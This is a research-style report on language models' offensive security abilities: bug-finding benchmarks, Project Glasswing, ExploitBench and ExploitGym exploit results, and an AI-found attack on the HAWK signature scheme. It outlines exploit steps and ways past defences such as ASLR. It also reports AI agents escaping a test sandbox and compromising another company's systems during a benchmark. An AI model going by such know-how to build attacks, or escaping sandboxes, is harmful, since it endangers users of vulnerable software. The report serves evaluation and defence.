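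The final is weaker evidence of language models' ability than it seems. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and it found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C. They had aimed it at the right parts of each program, which the teams' systems had to find themselves. In Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules, the fuzzer found only 4 of 23. One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzers to find bugs and used models for little more than preparing inputs. It still earned the second-highest score for demonstrating flaws in C, although some rivals' systems had stopped working partway through. Most teams combined fuzzers and models, and some passed a model's failed attempts to their fuzzers in the hope that a small change would cause a crash.

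### CyberGym

CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from OSS-Fuzz, spanning 188 programs. The agent receives the unpatched source code and a description of the flaw, with details such as its type, cause and rough location. It must write an input that triggers a sanitizer in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. Testing the patched version checks that the agent has hit the right flaw. The best score in Wang and colleagues' paper was 22%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

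Epoch AI lists a score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 and considers Mythos Preview to have essentially reached the maximum, which is below 100% partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. The instructions also do not make clear that only the described flaw counts, so an agent can lose marks by triggering a different flaw in the same program. Anthropic found that leading models cause some crash in at least 95% of the tasks.

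Even a perfect score would not show that a model can find bugs that fuzzers miss, because a fuzzer found every flaw in the set first. The descriptions also remove most of the work of searching for the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark for the whole process, also draws on OSS-Fuzz. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the best models, so the debate has depended on results from real software.

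### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic withheld most details to give users time to install patches.

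Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations using CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. By May, the count had risen to about 3.6 times its 2025 level. It covers every kind of flaw, so it does not show how many memory-corruption bugs the organisations found.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

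By 22 May, however, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic had already explained the low number of patches. It said that most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for a fix, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that others were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down. The low number was therefore weak evidence that the flaws were not real, but Schneier's objection that people could not check the figures was fair.

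### The dispute over discovery

The main disagreement is about whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. The heavy spending on Project Glasswing makes this hard to judge, because a bigger search finds more bugs with any model. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher still thought Mythos Preview was an improvement because it found more with less careful instructions.

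AISLE, a start-up that sells a competing system, tested whether small or cheap models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight of them a function from FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The function contained a 17-year-old buffer overflow that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. All eight models detected it. Fort then gave six of them the patched version, and only one correctly identified the flaw as fixed in all three tries.

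Choosing the function for the models also spared them the hardest part of the work, finding it among millions of lines of code. In *System Over Model*, Fort addressed this by running about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel through GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed automatic checks. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. Model usage for the whole project cost less than $100. But in a separate test on known flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, some were not found by any model.

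AISLE's full system did better. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that three of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026 came from AISLE, and another three came from an Anthropic researcher using Claude.

Curl was a hard test because earlier AI tools had already searched it, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Mythos Preview's scan in May 2026 found no memory-safety flaws. Of the five vulnerabilities it claimed to find, one was real but minor, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thought modern AI tools in general were far better than traditional code analysers.

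Mozilla's results suggest the opposite. In an announcement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Mozilla credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 22 security bugs fixed in Firefox 148 and Mythos Preview with 271 fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, a rating it gives to bugs that show signs of a dangerous memory error, such as a use-after-free, that ordinary browsing could trigger. It does not usually build an exploit to check. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

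Mozilla built a new automated search between the two counts, so the jump from 22 to 271 is not a fair comparison of the two models. Its April figures are more useful. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Only about 37 of them came from running the same automated search with models other than Mythos Preview. That suggests an advantage for Mythos Preview, but Mozilla gives no figures for how long it ran each model.

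Cloudflare, a web delivery and security company, ran Mythos Preview and other models on its own code. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs when run in the same scaffold, but tended to stop after describing a bug, without determining whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview hedged less and gave clearer steps for reproducing a bug, so staff needed less time to decide what to fix. False alarms were more common in C and C++ than in memory-safe languages, which prevent many memory errors automatically.

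False alarms have become less common but are still frequent in some settings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' findings were false, though the rate fell as the company taught them about its products.

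AI could find serious memory bugs before Mythos Preview, and much cheaper models can find some of the bugs it finds, as sceptics say. But the sceptics have not shown that those models could match Mozilla's results. AISLE's cheap scan produced hundreds of findings, which yielded a handful of bugs. Mozilla and Cloudflare provide good evidence that Mythos Preview's findings are easier to act on, which matters a lot when people cannot review them all. Neither shows how many more bugs it finds for the same money, and Epoch AI leaves that question open.

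### Evidence since June 2026

The Mythos Preview scan missed many of curl's vulnerabilities. Curl's next release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* calls a record for the project. AISLE found six of them, including three memory errors, and credits users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each. One of AISLE's six dated from 2001, so it was in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. This does not prove that AISLE's system is better, because it compares one scan with weeks of work by many researchers. A specialist could also spend a week on curl and find little. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues, of which curl's team had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

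More data on Project Glasswing arrived in September, when Anthropic updated its public ledger of findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |

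Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawals than fixes. But fixes take time, so it is better to compare withdrawals with the whole ledger. Withdrawals and duplicates make up 9% of all entries, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim. The claim could still prove too high, because most of the reported findings have no confirmed outcome. The records are also inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard lists more than twice as many patched flaws (421) as the ledger.

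Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity's figures. Counts of serious flaws are therefore unreliable when they depend on the model's own ratings.

Work published by Bajaj and colleagues in October supports the view that finding bugs does not require a restricted model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with fuzzing to find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers so far.

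In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found the other four to be wrong. The false-alarm rate was 9% if any real bug counts as a success, but 89% if only vulnerabilities count. The 11% confirmation rate was also lower than the 15–16% that Stenberg (2026) gave in *High-Quality Chaos* for curl's incoming reports in April, although the team had since become stricter about what it called a vulnerability.

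By then, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and AI had played some part in every report they had received in recent months. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Even in a program written in C, most flaws researchers now find with AI may not be memory corruption.

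## Turning memory-corruption bugs into working exploits

A crash shows that a memory bug is real, but it rarely gives an attacker more than a stopped program. In the chat program described earlier, a nickname that overwrites the logout address with random letters makes the program jump to a place that probably holds no code, and the operating system shuts the program down. To take control, an attacker has to write an address that leads somewhere useful, which requires knowing how the program's memory is arranged.

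Attackers usually build an exploit in steps. They first use the bug to gain a small, repeatable ability, such as reading a few bytes past the end of a record, and then use that to gain a larger one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this with a bug in V8. The agent began with a five-line script that crashed a debugging build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the version people use. It worked out the cause and changed the script so that V8 mistook an ordinary object for a piece of text and read past its end. The data there showed where other objects were. The agent then forged an object that let it read any memory in the program, and finally redirected a routine function call to a command of its choice.

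Wang and colleagues had switched off several defences for this test. When they switched them back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

### What the defences obstruct

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in a different place each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite the logout address doesn't know what to write there. But the system moves each region of memory as a block, and one leaked address can reveal where the rest of its region is, so attackers try to read memory before they write to it. The operating system's kernel has its own version, KASLR, which picks a new location each time the machine starts.

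A stack canary protects the stack, where a program keeps each function's temporary data and the address to return to when the function ends. The compiler adds a secret number in front of that address, and the program checks the number before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, so the program stops. Canaries don't protect memory outside the stack, so one would not protect the chat program's logout address if the account record were stored elsewhere, and it would not stop a typical use-after-free.

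Sandboxes limit what an attacker can reach after corrupting some memory. V8's heap sandbox keeps a web page's JavaScript objects in a separate region of memory. Objects refer to anything outside that region by its position in a table instead of by its address, so an attacker who corrupts an object can't simply point it at the rest of the program. Browsers put another sandbox around the whole process that runs the page. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares running code in the V8 process to taking over a browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker still has to escape the outer sandbox.

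### ExploitBench's ladder

ExploitBench tests models on 41 V8 bugs with the heap sandbox, ASLR and canaries on. The model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. Lee and Brumley group their 16 capabilities into five stages, shown here with the number of bugs on which four of the nine models reached each stage:

| Stage | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
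|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the code | Make V8 run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | Make the vulnerable version misbehave, usually by crashing | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gain limited control | Locate or forge objects, or read or write memory, inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gain general memory access | Read or write memory outside the sandbox, or find out where ASLR has put things | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
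| Run code | Make the program carry out the attacker's instructions | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having the patch makes the early stages easier. An attacker can find the faulty code mostly by reading the patch, and some patches include a test that helps trigger the bug.

The test program checks for memory access by hiding a random number in memory, which the exploit has to return. The exploit must succeed three times with different memory layouts, so an address the model copied from an earlier run or a published exploit won't work. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

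### Where models stopped on ExploitBench

Five of the eight public models gained some control inside the heap sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 got outside it, on two bugs. On one of those, it could redirect the program but not run its own code, though it completed that attack in Codex, in a run that cost $17.80. No other public model ran code on any bug. Cheng and colleagues count two successes with a company's own tool on the public scoreboard and one in the paper, both far below Mythos Preview's 18.

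Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning ability and that longer runs would not have helped much. Each run was limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. Failed runs ended with very different numbers of turns left, but most would have ended at the limit if a shortage of turns had been the cause. In a separate set of runs, extra prompts told models to keep going if they stopped early and to submit what they had. With these prompts, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained limited control rose from 13 to 22, while the number on which it got outside the sandbox fell from two to one.

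Lee and Brumley also claim that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their own figures contradict this. In its successful attacks, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran code between turns 110 and 200. Longer runs might therefore help more than they suggest, at least for models already close to escaping.

The type of bug mattered a lot for the public models. They did best on type confusion in WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser, where the relevant code is small and in one place. They did badly on bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Exploiting these requires following several stages of translation and working out when each one happens. The type of bug made less difference to Mythos Preview, whose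 18 successes included six WebAssembly bugs, three from the compiler group and nine from an older collection.

These bugs are public, and some have published exploits, so Mythos Preview may have benefited from its training. But for one bug, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information described the technique.

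Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each. With three runs on each of 41 bugs, it exploited 18, at about $1,400 per exploited bug. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a bug of this kind, so the model was already cheap compared with the value of its results. With the extra prompts, it exploited 16 bugs, including three it had not exploited before, which brought the total to 21.

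Mythos Preview achieved its 18 successes under easier conditions than a real attacker would face, so they do not mean it could take over 44% of computers with an unpatched V8 bug. The collection contains only bugs that experts know or strongly suspect are exploitable, and the model could practise on the exact version it had to attack. A real attacker may not know the victim's version, and also needs to avoid detection and escape the browser's outer sandbox.

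### ExploitGym's three kinds of target

ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8, and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. To succeed, it must use that flaw to run code that can read a protected secret.

Each agent had two hours per task and a single attempt, with the main defences off. Wang and colleagues also arranged for the companies' usual safeguards to be off. With OpenAI's default safeguards on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. These were the results for the three best models:

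| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) | 38 (7%) |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) | 15 (8%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) | 54 (6%) |

The best three models had almost the same success rates on V8 as on ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but it only looks that way in the raw counts because the benchmark has nearly three times as many ordinary programs. Mythos Preview's success rate did drop on kernel tasks, from 21% to 6%. GPT-5.5's rate fell much less, and it solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks.

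The rates also depend on how many flaws in each group are exploitable, which nobody knows exactly. Most of the flaws in ordinary programs came from fuzzers, which find many crashes that can't be exploited. Part of the kernel group came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for working kernel exploits, so people had already exploited those flaws. Impossible tasks are therefore less likely to be the only reason for the low kernel scores.

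Kernels are harder to exploit partly because every program on the machine shares the kernel's memory. Other programs keep adding and removing data there, so an attacker has trouble predicting what will sit next to a corrupted object. Many kernel bugs are also races, which occur only if two operations overlap at the right moment, and the attacker can't fully control the timing. Small differences in version or settings can change the kernel's behaviour enough to require a new approach. Failed attempts are also hard for the agent to diagnose, because a crash leaves few clues and debugging a kernel takes special equipment or software.

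Agents often broke in through a different flaw from the one they were given. In most of these cases, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the original one. In a few, it decided that it could not exploit the original flaw and searched the program for others. When successes through any flaw are counted, Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, so the two models would be nearly equally useful to an attacker who didn't care which flaw they used.

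An AI judge decided whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human experts on 58 cases. One agreed with the experts every time and the other on all but two.

Mythos Preview solved more tasks when given six hours instead of two, and it was still solving new ones at the end. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and no new ones after that. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven, fewer than its predecessor, because it often decided quickly that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. Counting the longer runs, all the models together solved 239 tasks.

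### ExploitGym with the defences on

Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks that each model had solved, this time with defences such as ASLR, canaries and the V8 heap sandbox on:

| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |

Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 tasks (29%), and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 120 (about 18%). The other four models solved none. The agents mostly used known methods to get past the defences. Against ASLR, for example, some changed only part of an address and guessed the few unknown digits, and some found the kernel's location through a side channel.

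Only solved tasks were repeated with the defences on, so the 45 successes are a minimum for Mythos Preview. It might have exploited a few of the other 741, though probably not many, since it had failed them without defences. Repeating only solved tasks also makes the defences look more effective than they are. Each model first had one attempt per task, and some successes were probably lucky, so it would have failed some of those tasks on a second attempt even without defences. Repeating them with the defences still off would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

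Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew when the defences were on, from 1.3 times as many tasks solved to 2.1 times as many. On V8, it kept 45% of its successes with the defences on, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5. This is consistent with ExploitBench, where the heap sandbox stopped almost every model other than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead on the kernel, though.

### A kernel exploit that needed an expert

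Bajaj and colleagues give a detailed example of where an agent got stuck as they tried to exploit the Linux networking bug from the previous section. They were competing for a kernelCTF reward, so the exploit had to work with the kernel's defences on. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and a collection of public and private exploitation techniques, and the team guided it through the harder steps.

The bug makes the kernel free the same piece of memory twice. To exploit it, an attacker needs to put their own data in that memory between the two frees. But the second free came almost immediately, and a built-in check detected it and stopped the attack. The agent spent two days trying to get around the check and failed. A human expert then realised that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second free, which left enough time to reuse the memory. The agent then completed the exploit, and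 the team won $10,000.

The agent also needed help choosing what to put in the freed memory. It tried well-known techniques one after another and learned that each was unsuitable only when it failed. An expert who knew how the kernel sorted different kinds of data could rule them out in advance. Once the team explained this, the agent chose a suitable kind of data.

In work published in October 2026, Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex vulnerabilities in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. But their result applies to Opus 4.6, which solved only one kernel task on ExploitGym even with the defences off. GPT-5.5 solved eight with the defences on and without expert help, though those flaws may have been easier. The case studied by Bajaj and colleagues shows that a model can carry out most of a difficult exploit and still lack the one idea that makes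 it possible, but a single case can't show what every model needs.

They also warn against treating a model's earlier success in exploiting the FreeBSD operating system on its own as evidence about Linux. By their account, FreeBSD lacks stack canaries and KASLR by default, so an attacker who has corrupted memory there has much less left to do.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview estimate is for the version that partners received in April 2026. An earlier version scored close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people saw no difference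 between the two models.

The index also includes web attacks, cyber ranges and thefts from smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency), so the seven months don't measure progress on memory corruption alone. Still, ExploitBench and ExploitGym were among the main reasons for the jump. Epoch AI adjusted the ExploitGym scores for flaws that nobody could exploit and found that the exact adjustment made little difference.

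These results are better evidence of a leap than the disputed counts of newly discovered flaws, because every model worked on the same bugs. They aren't perfectly independent, because Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions that the other models did not get.

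### GPT-6 Astra and other newer models

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four months later, though the public version refuses to write exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores for models without their usual safeguards:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 flaws from June–August 2026 |
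|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

The Fable scores come from Mythos, Anthropic's name for the same models with fewer safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets full credit for an ExploitBench bug if it runs code in any of five attempts, and otherwise gets credit for the share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated. A model's score can therefore be higher than the share of bugs on which it ran code. Nine of the 16 capabilities don't require escaping the heap sandbox, so a model that never escaped could score up to 56%. Astra's 100% means that it ran code on all 41 bugs, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview in three attempts.

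OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of these bugs in training. In OpenAI's example, Astra received the patch for one flaw but could not exploit that flaw. It then recalled a different old flaw in the same version of V8 and used that to run code. Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable exploit for the first flaw.

The example also shows a weakness in ExploitBench, whose automatic checks confirm that the model ran code but not which flaw it used. Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges because such judges can make mistakes, but ExploitGym uses one to reject exploits that rely on a flaw other than the intended one. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the perfect score is poor evidence that a model can exploit a flaw it has never read about.

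OpenAI's newer set is better for that purpose. It contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, and the model must run code in V8 and in official releases of Chrome. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate rose to 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. Memorisation probably explains only part of the fall from 100% on the old test to 39% on the new one, because the old test gave points for partial progress and some of the new flaws may not allow code execution.

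Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, about three times the 13% that GPT-5.5 scored in the original two-hour test a few months earlier, but different test conditions seem to account for a large part of that gap. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives a June score of 25.95% for the same GPT-5.5. It also gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for approved defenders, which puts Astra only about three points ahead of a model from June. If only 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution, as estimated earlier, Astra exploited 61–71% of those that do.

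Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw in open-source software, and neither includes Windows, iOS or Android. Attackers of closed-source programs first have to work out what the compiled code does. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on its first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Keeping source code private is therefore becoming a weaker defence.

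Tests on current systems are harder because nobody tells the model where the flaw is or whether one exists. In the Irregular test mentioned earlier, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the top "elite" ones. It found an unknown memory bug in a widely used database and turned it into an exploit that ran commands on the server. It did the same with a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's outer sandbox turned off. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

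OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports stronger results from tests led by the company's experts. Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI does not name either product or give the number of attempts. The two reports can both be right if they used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Together they suggest that Astra could complete such attacks sometimes but not reliably. These skills can also cause harm without a deliberate attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents compromised another company's systems while running ExploitGym.

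A less capable model had already shown how quickly an attacker can use a new patch. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to escape from a sandboxed program. It looked through the program's public code and noticed a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, which the installed version didn't have yet. The model worked out the flaw and escaped five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that included the fix.

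## Breaking the mathematics of ciphers and signatures

Cryptanalysis is the search for flaws in the design of ciphers. Such a flaw affects every product that uses the cipher, however carefully programmers wrote the code. A browser maker can patch a bug in its own product, but replacing a cipher inside chips and other devices can take years. An attacker may also be able to decrypt messages recorded long before anyone found the flaw.

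Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. By the time of publication, Mythos Preview had found a weakness that ended a signature scheme's chances of becoming a US standard.

### Counting the operations

Cryptographers measure strength by the number of operations the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who tries them all needs up to 2^128 operations. If nobody knows a faster attack, the cipher has 128 bits of security. Each bit of security lost halves the work, so losing ten bits reduces it by a factor of about a thousand.

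A million computers, each performing a trillion operations a second, would finish 2^64 operations in about 18 seconds, 2^90 in about 39 years and 2^128 in about 11 trillion years. Many attacks also need a huge amount of memory or a huge number of encrypted messages.

A practical break is an attack that someone can run. A theoretical break takes fewer operations than the designers claimed an attack would need, but still too many to run. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations on a scheme with a claimed strength of 128 bits.

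Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers often attack a reduced-round cipher, which runs fewer rounds, to find out how much safety margin the full one has. Each added round can make an attack much harder. For AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list take about 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so even an instant attack on five would not help anyone read real AES traffic.

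### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature proves that a message or software update came from the holder of a secret key. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break most of the signature schemes in use today. In 2022 NIST asked for additional designs that could resist quantum attacks. HAWK was one of nine to reach the third round in May 2026, and the only one based on lattices.

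A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a very simple lattice, like the crossing points on graph paper, and disguises it with a secret transformation. The public key describes the disguised lattice. Anyone who can work out a suitable transformation from the public key can forge signatures without access to the owner's computer.

Symmetries make this easier. If you reflect graph paper in one of its lines, the points on that line stay where they are and form a simpler grid with half as many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, but they had no way to find such a symmetry from the public key.

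Mythos Preview found one. The entries in a HAWK key are sums of powers of a special number, and the attack flips the sign of every odd power. Comparing the secret transformation with its flipped version gives a matrix that encodes the missing symmetry. The attacker can't make this comparison without the secret, but Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the matrix is also one of the shortest vectors in a second lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. That lattice has half as many dimensions as the original. The attacker searches it for short vectors, identifies the right one with a simple test, and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to obtain a working key.

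Straznickas and Weis, who work at Anthropic, ran the attack on two public keys for HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge, and recovered a working key for each. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. According to Anthropic, the attack reduces the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

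Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

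### What "half the strength" means

Anthropic says the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. Strength here means the exponent in the amount of work needed to break a key, so halving it reduces the work to its square root. An exact halving would have reduced 2^64 to 2^32, but the attack reduced it to 2^38.

The explanation lies in the size of the search. The slowest part of either attack is finding a shortest vector in a lattice, and the cost roughly doubles with every three or four extra dimensions. If *n* is the number in the scheme's name, the new attack needs a search in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. The old attack needed close to *n* dimensions for very large keys but noticeably fewer for small ones. The reduction therefore gets closer to half as the keys get larger:

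| Version | Dimensions to search | Rough cost of one search | Estimated cost of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge only) | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | – |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

The paper's rough formula gives 2^62 for the work previously needed to break HAWK-256, slightly below the 2^64 in Anthropic's post. The last column counts basic computing steps in more detail, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for a single search.

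The computation needed for the whole attack falls by less than half because the proof allows for millions of searches, whereas the old estimate assumed only 512 or 1,024. This allowance is probably too cautious, since one search was enough for the main step on HAWK-256. Straznickas and Weis also give a less certain estimate, based on how such searches usually behave, which puts the computation at about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. These exponents are close to half the original ones.

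The two larger versions were meant for real use, and nobody can break them in practice. Breaking HAWK-512 takes 2^108 operations, which would keep the million computers imagined earlier busy for about 10 million years. But its designers had aimed for 128 bits of security, as Aumasson (2026) points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, so this is a real theoretical break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its parameters, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the larger version could not have competed. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still listed the other eight candidates in October.

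### How original the HAWK attack was

People who knew HAWK well thought the missing step was small. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent calls it "modest". Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says there that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

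Other groups were also developing attacks on HAWK. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) presented an attack based on earlier human work. That attack needs a search in 3*n*/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for the AI's attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

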